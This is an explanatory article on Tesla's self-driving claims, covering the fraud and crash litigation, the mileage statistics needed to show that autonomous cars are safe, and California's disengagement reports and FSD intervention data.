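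Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two software packages on a new Model S, including $3,000 for FSD. He says Tesla persuaded him by claiming that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving and that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country within about a year.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed LoSavio to pursue fraud and negligence claims over both statements. In August 2025, she certified a class action in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, allowing thousands of Californian FSD buyers to sue together. The class action covered only the hardware claim and excluded buyers bound by Tesla's arbitration agreement, which requires them to settle disputes privately.

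To sue as a group, the buyers had to show that nearly all of them had seen each statement they challenged. The hardware claim was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla sells its cars directly, so Judge Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read that page. But Musk had made the cross-country prediction only four times, and two of his tweets about it drew roughly 300 and 2,300 responses. Lin therefore excluded the prediction from the class action without deciding whether it was honest.

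Tesla pointed to its disclaimers. The website said self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval", and the manuals said the technology was meant to assist the driver. Lin replied that a buyer could believe both that the hardware was ready and that approval would come later. The manuals covered only what the car could do at the time. There was also evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California, so the wording may have led buyers to blame regulators for a technical delay.

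Tesla also argued that some customers had regarded the hardware claim as puffery. The claim is hard to see as puffery because the website specifically promised hardware good enough for self-driving at a safety level well above a human's. Musk later said on an earnings call that owners who had bought FSD would need their "hardware 3" computer replaced, and that computer is newer than the one in LoSavio's car. His statement is strong evidence against the original claim. The owners' expert also argued that the cars lacked necessary sensors such as lidar, but that argument is weaker now that Teslas without lidar carry passengers with no driver.

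The case forced Tesla to produce some unpublished data. In December 2019, for example, more than 11 million people visited its website but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Tesla said this proved that few buyers had seen the claim. Lin answered that most visitors to the site were not shopping for FSD. The public copy of her order redacts the price of the packages and the number of buyers.

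On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the class certification. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case is still pending. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If they fail, each owner would have to sue separately over a few thousand dollars, which would rarely be worth the cost.

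### The $243 million verdict

On 25 April 2019, three days after the investor day, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

This case was about responsibility for a death and an injury, not what buyers had paid for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Reuters reports that Tesla often responds to lawsuits over serious crashes by citing its warnings that the driver must supervise. The jury placed two-thirds of the responsibility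 elsewhere but did not accept that the driver's duty to pay attention cleared Tesla entirely.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Applying that cap to the $43 million in compensatory damages would cut the total award to about $172 million.

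Tesla has settled most other cases of this kind. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when the Model S he was driving on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California. His family's lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements had misled people about the system. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed their fraud claim to proceed, finding the name itself misleading. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that his ruling meant a jury could hear Musk's years of self-driving promises as evidence. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before any jury heard them.

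### What the rulings mean for safety

None of these cases tested Tesla's published safety statistics, and no federal agency seems eager to test them. When Reuters asked NHTSA about the statistics in May 2026, the agency referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment. The FTC had brought no enforcement action against Tesla, eight years after the consumer groups first asked it to investigate.

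None of these decisions established how safely Tesla's software drives. Cox found that Tesla's marketing implied the cars needed less supervision than they did, which could be true whether drivers using FSD crash more or less often than other drivers. Renaming the software also does not change how it drives. Tesla's win against its shareholders did not show that the technology was safe. The Ninth Circuit took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, and held only that the investors had not shown this to be false. The Miami jury examined one crash in detail, so its verdict does not show how often Teslas crash.

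Wording can still affect safety by changing what drivers do. If nearly half of them think it is safe to let go of the wheel because a system is called Autopilot, some will probably do it, even though a Level 2 car needs their attention. Clearer names may therefore prevent some crashes in cars that need supervision, but not in robotaxis, which have no driver.

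## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Companies often support a claim that their cars are safe with the number of miles the cars have driven without a serious crash. But human drivers have serious crashes so rarely that even a car that drives much worse than they do can go a long way without one. A clean record is good evidence of safety only if a worse car would probably have crashed over the same distance.

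### Working out the mileage

Suppose that a car has R crashes per mile on average, that every mile carries the same small risk, and that one crash makes the next neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of getting through one mile without a crash is 1 − R, so the chance of getting through n miles is 1 − R multiplied by itself n times. When R is tiny, this comes very close to

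chance of no crashes in n miles = e^(−R × n)

where e is about 2.718. A car that averages one crash per 100,000 miles has a 37 per cent chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without one.

To show that a car's crash rate is below R, a company needs a crash-free run so long that a car with a rate of R would be unlikely to manage it. How unlikely depends on the confidence level, C. At 95 per cent confidence, a car with a rate of R must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Setting the chance equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

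crash-free miles needed = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The car therefore has to go three times the benchmark's average distance between crashes without having one.

A car exactly as bad as the benchmark would pass this test by luck one time in twenty. This does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

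### Deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to deaths. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. The cars would have to drive three times that distance, about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

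Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level the formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99 per cent it gives about 420 million. If there were a single death, the cars would need about 435 million miles in total to support the original claim at 95 per cent confidence.

All this would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent takes far more driving, because chance has a large effect on small counts. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than humans would take about 5 billion miles with a 50 per cent chance of missing a real improvement, or 11 billion with a 20 per cent chance. Showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

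*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from SAE International, objected that RAND and others had used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, which assumes about 99 deaths, and the 275-million-mile figure does not use the bell curve at all. The objection matters more for cars that are much safer than human drivers. If a car's death rate is 90 per cent below the human one, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a perfect car needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that such a car would have a better than 90 per cent chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers within 435 million miles, so its maker would not need billions.

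### More common crashes

The required distance falls as the event becomes more common. Kalra and Paddock's figures, all at 95 per cent confidence, show by how much:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
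| Miles to prove a 20 per cent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Other estimates of the human crash rate are similar. *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) cites NHTSA data showing one crash per 492,000 miles. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, uses one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, a car would need 1.5 million crash-free miles to show that it matches human drivers. In *I get and review Tesla FSD*, on his website, he adds that people have an insurance claim about every 250,000 miles and a "ding" about every 100,000. A car could show that it matches the human rate for dings by driving 300,000 miles without one.

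The drawback is that minor crashes are a poor guide to fatal ones, because automated cars may have a different mix of the two from human drivers. They might have relatively fewer fatal crashes, since alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of those, according to Kalra and Paddock, and software can't be drunk. On the other hand, a car might avoid minor crashes at low speed in town and still fail to detect a stopped lorry at highway speed.

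The human benchmark is also less certain for minor crashes, because many drivers never report them. Including unreported crashes, Kalra and Paddock estimate a rate of 382 per 100 million miles, double the reported rate. Using that rate would halve the crash-free distance needed, to about 780,000 miles.

Google's early test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Researchers who compared them with human drivers found that the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but had driven too few miles for any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

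In a Forbes article excerpted in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, Templeton (2026) wrote that people see a car make 200 perfect drives in a row and conclude that it is "almost there", when it is only 1 per cent of the way. The rule of three supports his point, because 200 perfect drives rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 67 drives. At that rate, a car used to commute every weekday would fail about once every seven weeks on average.

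### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On an earnings call in July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor on board, with "zero notable incidents". Compton quoted him as saying that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary".

"Notable" is not a standard category of crash, so outsiders cannot tell what it leaves out. Even if Tesla had defined the word and someone independent had confirmed that there were no notable incidents, the rule of three means the record would rule out only rates worse than about one such incident per 127,000 miles.

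If "notable" meant serious enough for a police report, an average human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of matching Tesla's record, and a car that crashed twice as often would have a 22 per cent chance. The mileage is even weaker evidence about deaths, because a car 50 times as deadly as the average human driver would have an 81 per cent chance of killing nobody in 380,000 miles.

Elluswamy nevertheless told investors that the result showed cars could drive safely "with just cameras", contrary to the view of "so-called experts". The record shows that Tesla's cars can drive a considerable distance using cameras, but it is far too short to show whether they drive as safely as a person.

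If Tesla leaves out crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, it has to leave the same kind of crash out of the figures for human drivers. That would lower the human crash rate and raise the mileage Tesla needs to show that its cars are safe.

Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, questioned the figure of zero because government documents had listed at least 17 robotaxi incidents by May. Those reports are weaker evidence against Elluswamy than they seem, since most of the service's driving was done with a monitor in the car. The Standard, in *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, reported a total of 2.5 million paid miles, and the 380,000 miles without a monitor were only about 15 per cent of that.

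Tesla's unsupervised mileage had passed 1 million miles by 3 September, and 苏 reported nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of that month. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised rides or testing.

If all 10 million miles were unsupervised, they would be enough for a useful test of police-reported crashes. Average human drivers would have about 20 such crashes in that distance, so 12 or fewer would show with 95 per cent confidence that Tesla's cars do better. Tesla gave no further details with its announcement, and nobody can run the test without a crash count for the same miles. The distance is still very short for a test of deaths, since human drivers would cause about 0.1 in 10 million miles.

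### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that the driver stays the same, but Tesla keeps changing the software. More than 80 per cent of the unsupervised miles up to the end of September came after the July announcement. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the update made nothing worse.

One remedy is to restart the count with every major release, but this makes it easier to cheat. Suppose a company's cars crash exactly as often as people do, and the company restarts its count after every crash. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the required distance, so the company would need about 20 attempts, on average, to get a clean record to publish. To prevent this, the company would have to announce in advance when the count starts and which software it covers.

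According to The Standard, Tesla often limited its service to outlying areas. Starting on easier roads is sensible, but the human benchmark then has to come from similar roads. The website Driverless Future reports that interstate highways carried about a quarter of US mileage in 2015 but had only about 12 per cent of fatal accidents. A car that drove only on interstates, and as safely as people do there, would look about twice as safe as the average driver. Against the interstate benchmark, the 275 million miles required would become about 570 million.

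Crashes may not be independent either. If a person misjudges a junction, the error is that driver's alone, but thousands of self-driving cars can share a software flaw and fail in the same week, perhaps after a bad update or in the first ice storm of winter. A million miles driven in sunshine provide hardly any evidence of how safely the cars drive on ice.

The human benchmark fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. It includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Without them the benchmark would be lower, and an automated car would have to drive more miles to show that it was as safe.

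### Musk's mileage targets

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide regulatory approval to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles". Tesla's cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day, a pace that would reach 6 billion in about five and a half years. His estimate is of the same order of magnitude as RAND's larger figures, but he did not explain how he arrived at it or what crash rate the cars had to achieve over those miles.

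Musk also noted that Americans had one road death per 89 million miles and that Autopilot would soon have driven more than twice that distance. Driving twice that distance, 178 million miles, without a death would rule out only death rates worse than one per 59 million miles, so it could not show that Autopilot was as safe as the average driver. A driver did die that year in a crash with Autopilot on. Musk planned to drop the "beta" label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. Showing that its death rate was ten times lower would take at least 2.75 billion miles without a death.

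Musk later repeated the 6-billion-mile estimate while Tesla was testing FSD with customers, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. In January 2026, he responded to a discussion of Nvidia's self-driving plans by writing that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" were needed for safe unsupervised driving, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026).

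Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) called this a moved goalpost. That is a little unfair, because the first figure was about regulators' approval and the second was about how much data the software needed to learn from. But a training target is even less useful as a test of safety, because software can learn from that much data and still drive unsafely.

Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, and Carscoops reported that 3.7 billion of them were in cities. Reaching that total did not lead Tesla to give owners unsupervised driving.

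The size of Tesla's fleet weakens one part of RAND's argument. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepted the 8.8-billion-mile calculation but asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, covering that distance would take 14 years instead of 400. In spring 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD, enough to cover 8.8 billion miles in ten months and 275 million in under ten days. Driverless mileage is also growing, and Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's had reached 220 million by March.

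But Tesla's billions of miles had a human at the wheel, ready to prevent a crash. Those miles can show how safe the software and an attentive driver are together. To learn how safe the software would be alone, someone has to work out what would have happened each time the driver took over.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Self-driving cars need to drive hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to prove that they are safe enough for those roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were already on the road. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulations and tests of particular scenarios, but expected uncertainty to remain.

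In 2018 Kalra told the Los Angeles Times that lawmakers have to write rules for driverless cars without knowing how safe the cars are. She argued that a ban lasting until their safety was settled would never end, and that it might shut out cars far safer than human drivers. Mistakenly keeping a safe car off the road also leads to deaths, and the United States had more than 32,000 road deaths in 2013.

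She and Paddock proposed rules that would change as evidence arrives. Regulators would begin with pilot projects, review the results on a schedule and adjust the safety requirements.

It is safer to start with a small fleet. A system twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths on average over 10 million miles. If it also had twice as many police-reported crashes, it would have about 40 over that distance, compared with 20 for human drivers, which is enough of a difference to expose the problem before the fleet grows. A pilot of this size could still miss a car that rarely has minor crashes but is unusually prone to fatal ones.

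Templeton is more permissive. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, he compares automated cars with teenagers, who get a licence after a very basic test because we presume they will drive about as well as other teenagers, and who lose it if their record is bad enough. A weakness of the comparison is that we know how teenagers drive from the millions who came before them, but a new automated system has no such history. If the system drives badly, it may also do so in thousands of cars at once.

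That is a reason to limit the number of cars at first, which is compatible with Kalra's argument. She also insisted on the honest and accurate use of safety statistics. Her approach depends on this, because regulators can't adjust their rules to the evidence if a company reports only how many miles its cars have driven.

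## Counting disengagements and interventions

Miles driven with a human at the wheel are of little use for judging a driverless car unless someone records how often the human had to take over. California required companies to keep this record for their test cars for more than a decade, and the state's DMV published the figures every year. Journalists, investors and some of the companies used the figures to rank the companies, although the DMV told them not to. The DMV stopped using the measure in 2026.

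### California's reports

Every company with a California permit to test self-driving cars on public roads had to file a disengagement report by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a car with nobody at the wheel, it meant switching the system off to protect the occupants, the public or the car itself.

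Companies had to report each car's monthly mileage and, for each disengagement, the kind of road, the cause, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. Two companies filed nothing for 2019, and the DMV revoked their permits, according to the trade site The Robot Report.

The reports covered only part of the testing. Companies could leave out simulations, private test tracks, driving in other states and any system below Level 3, including driver assistance such as Autopilot. They could also leave out cars running under the deployment permit needed to offer their technology commercially, so their best cars could drop out of the figures just as they began to serve the public.

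The DMV warned in *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), as it had in earlier years, that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. Its spokesman Marty Greenstein had explained to reporters in 2020 that permit holders test "in different ways, locations and conditions", as quoted by Claims Journal. But anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements, and many people did. These are some of the results from The Robot Report's tables:

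| Company | Test miles, 2019 | Disengagements, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 206 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 1.1 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 141 | 100 | 95 |
| Toyota | 1,817 | 2,947 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Tesla | 12.2 | 0 | No test miles | No disengagements |

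Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ranked first, but with only six disengagements its lead over Waymo could be due to chance. Its long-run average could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Baidu's figure also rose almost ninetyfold in a year, which is too much for chance to explain. The rise could have come from better software, easier roads or a change in what Baidu chose to report, and the totals can't be used to tell which.

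Waymo changed its mind about the measure around this time. *An update on Waymo disengagements in California* (Waymo, 2019) reported that the company's distance between disengagements had almost doubled, from 5,595 miles in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018. Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better", though it also wanted people to look at other data. A year later, when Baidu was ahead of it on this measure, Waymo said the measure gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

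Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told reporters that some of these objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

### Tesla's twelve miles

Tesla held a testing permit but hardly used it. In 2016 it reported just over 500 autonomous miles, driven in four Model X prototypes mostly to film demonstrations, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*. It reported none for the next two years.

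Tesla reported 12.2 miles for 2019, the year of the robotaxi promise. Its lawyer Eric Williams told the DMV that one car had made a single demonstration run in April, on streets and highways around the company's Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that result rules out only rates higher than about one disengagement every four miles.

Williams argued that Tesla had a better way to develop its software. It tested on tracks, in simulation and on roads without autonomous driving, and it ran unfinished features in shadow mode in customers' cars. He wrote that Tesla, unlike any other permit holder, had hundreds of thousands of such cars, which let it collect billions of miles of data.

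This was a reasonable account of how to train and debug software, but a poor substitute for a test record, because nobody can count takeovers in a car that a human is already driving. Tesla's public record of autonomous testing in California from 2017 to 2019 covered 12.2 miles.

Tesla again reported no autonomous miles for 2020, although some of its customers were trying out FSD on public roads that year. Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, called this odd in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021). Tesla classed FSD as driver assistance, which put it outside the reporting rules. Uber had once argued that its prototypes were only driver assistance as long as a safety driver sat in them. The DMV rejected that argument and threatened to cancel the cars' registrations. Templeton thought Tesla might have a case for cars driven by customers, but not for any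 that its own engineers had tested.

A reader objected that Tesla did not own most of the cars and could not report on them without breaching its customers' privacy. Privacy could be a reason to withhold locations and video, but a company can publish total miles and total takeovers without identifying anyone.

### Why the counts mislead

Templeton lists several kinds of events that are disengagements in the ordinary sense of the word. A test driver may take over to prevent a collision, out of a fear that turns out to be groundless, because the car is slow to proceed at a junction and is holding up traffic, or just to take a break. The software may also report a fault. California asked companies to report only software failures and takeovers that safety "required", and each company decided for itself what that meant.

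Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out the cases in which nothing bad would have happened. Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, but it changes the figures a lot. Suppose two companies have identical cars, and each has 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. Simulation would show that 95 of each company's takeovers were unnecessary. The company that reports all 100 gets 1,000 miles per disengagement, and the one that reports only the other five gets 20,000.

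Company policy also affects the count. In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Chris Urmson of Aurora wrote that his test drivers took over whenever the car met a situation it had not yet learned to handle. For a time this included every unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. These takeovers were planned and did not mean the software had just made a mistake.

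Urmson also questioned whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry place with no other traffic were comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while several rivals also tested in suburbs or on freeways. A company could improve its figure by moving its cars to easier roads.

A company's disengagement rate can also stay flat while its software improves, if it moves to harder streets. According to Urmson's *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Aurora's cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile in 2019 as in 2018, and became able to make unprotected left turns. Yet the company had 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, only slightly fewer than the 11.5 of the year before. Urmson had an obvious interest in playing down a table in which Aurora came far behind Waymo,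 but his explanation that the driving got harder is plausible.

His most serious objection was that the measure could make testing more dangerous. In an interview quoted by Claims Journal, he said that if people judge a company by its disengagement rate, "you create this kind of odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure when deciding what to do. A driver who delays taking control to protect the company's figures may act too late.

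Waymo's method reduces that pressure. Waymo tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and later uses simulation to remove needless takeovers from its count. So the discretion that makes companies hard to compare may also make their testing safer. But outsiders have to trust Waymo's simulation.

The counts still have some value, because a car that needs help every mile is plainly not ready to drive alone under any definition. Templeton judged from the 2020 figures that companies with fewer than about 330 miles between disengagements were not ready, even though nobody could rank them against each other. A high figure is much weaker evidence of readiness, since a company can reach it with good software, quiet roads or a narrow definition.

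### From interventions to crashes

For a passenger in a driverless car, the important question is how often it would crash with nobody there to correct it. An intervention rate can help to answer that only with one more number:

crash rate without a driver ≈ crash rate with a driver + (intervention rate × share of interventions that averted a crash)

Suppose a car needs one critical intervention, a takeover to prevent a crash or other dangerous event, every 2,000 miles. Leaving aside crashes that happen even with a driver, the car alone would crash about every 20,000 miles if one in ten of these takeovers averted a crash, and about every 2 million miles if only one in a thousand did. Templeton puts the rate for human drivers at one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. The same intervention rate could therefore mean that the car crashes 25 times as often as the average driver or only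 a quarter as often.

The share is hard to find because a successful intervention prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin started to drive over a railway crossing as a train approached, and the safety monitor stopped it. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, said the car had not seen the danger, according to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*. The car may have been about to drive into the train's path, or it may have been about to brake. To judge which, an investigator would need the car's sensor recordings and a copy of the software to run on them.

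Only the company has the data to estimate how many disengagements would have led to contact, and even it has to guess how other road users would have reacted. Templeton reports that Waymo estimated about 130,000 miles between such disengagements in Chandler, Arizona. Readers can compare that figure with the human rate of about one "ding" every 100,000 miles, which they can't do with a plain disengagement rate.

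Nobody can apply Waymo's share to Tesla either. A nervous driver makes more unnecessary takeovers than a relaxed one, which lowers the share. The share also changes with the software, because engineers fix some kinds of mistake before others. Hetzner reports that Musk has Tesla's internal data on disengagements but refuses to release them.

### The end of California's reports

The DMV published the last of the annual reports on 20 February 2026. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies drove over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, about twice the previous year's 4.5 million.

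The DMV repeated its warning against comparisons, but the campaign group Consumer Watchdog still compared companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. It reported 646 miles per disengagement for the self-driving company Nuro, 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Amazon's Zoox, and argued from the gap that Uber should not put Nuro's technology into robotaxis.

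The group did not conclude that Zoox was three times as good as Waymo, though the table would imply this if it were a ranking. Nuro's figure had fallen from 2,044 the year before, which is more worrying because both figures are for the same company. But the totals do not show whether Nuro's software got worse, its roads got harder or its drivers became more cautious.

On 28 April 2026 California adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also require a minimum test mileage and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) before a company can move to the next kind of permit.

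Companies that test with a human at the wheel now report what the DMV calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" instead of disengagements. This is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company reports a failure only if the test driver took over in response, and must give the time, place and cause in plain language. In driverless tests, companies report each time a car becomes immobilised.

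Both kinds of tester also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car's speed drops by at least 3 metres per second and the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Monthly reports were to begin on 26 August, and quarterly reports for cars in commercial use by 30 September, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

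The DMV at first proposed to keep disengagement reports, but changed course after the industry objected. Companies had told it that, of the measures under discussion, disengagements had the least direct connection with safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* also mentions the burden of "overreporting" routine events.

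The criticism was sound, though the industry had a motive to object. Urmson had made much of the same criticism six years earlier. The braking rule is an improvement because a computer can apply it the same way to every company's data. Hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a car brakes for a child. The DMV raised its original threshold partly to avoid counting such harmless manoeuvres.

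The system-failure rule still leaves companies some discretion. A failed camera clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a company must report a case in which every part works as designed, the software misjudges a gap in traffic, and the test driver brakes. The old definition counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to act. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, the new reports could omit some of the most informative interventions. The reports also need not include an estimate of what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

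The reports exclude FSD in customers' cars as long as it counts as Level 2. But the DMV has added a list of evidence it may use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including media reports and demonstrations by the manufacturer. That could make it harder for a company to call a system self-driving in public while telling the regulator it is driver assistance.

### What Tesla owners and testers counted

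Since Tesla does not publish its intervention data, its customers have collected their own. The best-known source is the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester. Owners log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later, and the site recognises its top contributors every week. Musk has cited the tracker as proof of progress.

On the FSD Community Tracker, a disengagement is critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane, or out of courtesy to another driver, is non-critical. A tap on the accelerator that leaves the system on does not count as a disengagement. These definitions are clearer than California's were, but each owner still has to decide in the moment what is unsafe.

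The company AMCI Testing ran a more controlled test in 2024. Its drivers took a 2024 Model 3 running FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 more than 1,000 miles in a variety of driving environments. They intervened over 75 times, or about once every 13 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, was impressed by much of the driving but was most disturbed that the car could handle the same junction many times and then inexplicably fail.

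For version 12.5.1, owners reported 31 miles between disengagements of any kind and 174 between critical ones. So for much the same software, the distance was 13, 31 or 174 miles, depending on who was driving, where, and what they counted. AMCI's professionals watched for mistakes in one car on roads AMCI had picked, while the owners were mostly enthusiasts who chose their own trips. Neither the drivers nor the roads were a random sample in either case.

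The owners' figures have improved a great deal since then:

| Period | Software | Roads | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.5.1 | All | 174 |
| January 2025 | Latest at the time | City only | 40 |
| July 2025 | 13.2.9 | All | About 340 |
| June 2026 | Version 14 | All | About 1,950 |

The city figure comes from Fortune (2025), which reported 21 miles for earlier software. Highways are simpler, so more highway driving by owners can raise the overall average even if the software doesn't change.

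The latest figure comes from Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, which analyzes the records of 387 testers. Owners had been alarmed because the city average reached 9,300 miles for version 14.1, then fell steeply when Tesla released version 14.2 to many more cars. Roth checked whether inexperienced testers had caused the drop, but excluding those with under 50 miles made almost no difference. Among the 17 testers with usable records for both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose slightly. Roth concluded that the 9,300-mile average was a fluke because it came from a few early users who had driven too little to make it reliable.

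That is a convincing explanation of the peak, although 17 people are too few to rule out a modest decline. The broad improvement since 2024 is too large to be due to sampling error alone. But at 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, a car driving alone would match the human rate of police-reported crashes only if at most about one in 256 of those takeovers had averted such a crash, and the tracker has no data on that share.

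Roth tries to get around the problem by dividing Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. This ratio differs from the one in the formula because it includes only crashes that happened while a driver was supervising and omits every crash that a driver prevented.

Roth also projects that in around 2031 FSD will reach Waymo's old threshold for removing safety drivers, put at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements. This projection compares Tesla owners' judgements with Waymo's filtered reports. Some of Tesla's robotaxis already run without monitors, but they work in a limited area and may use different software, so the owners' average may not apply to them. Martinez thought in 2025 that the robotaxis' software was close to the owners', because the robotaxis made the same kinds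 of mistake.

A Tesla update in May 2026 added a display of the miles a car has driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. Like Urmson's test drivers, an owner with a long streak now has a small reason to hesitate before taking over, but the owner lacks their training.

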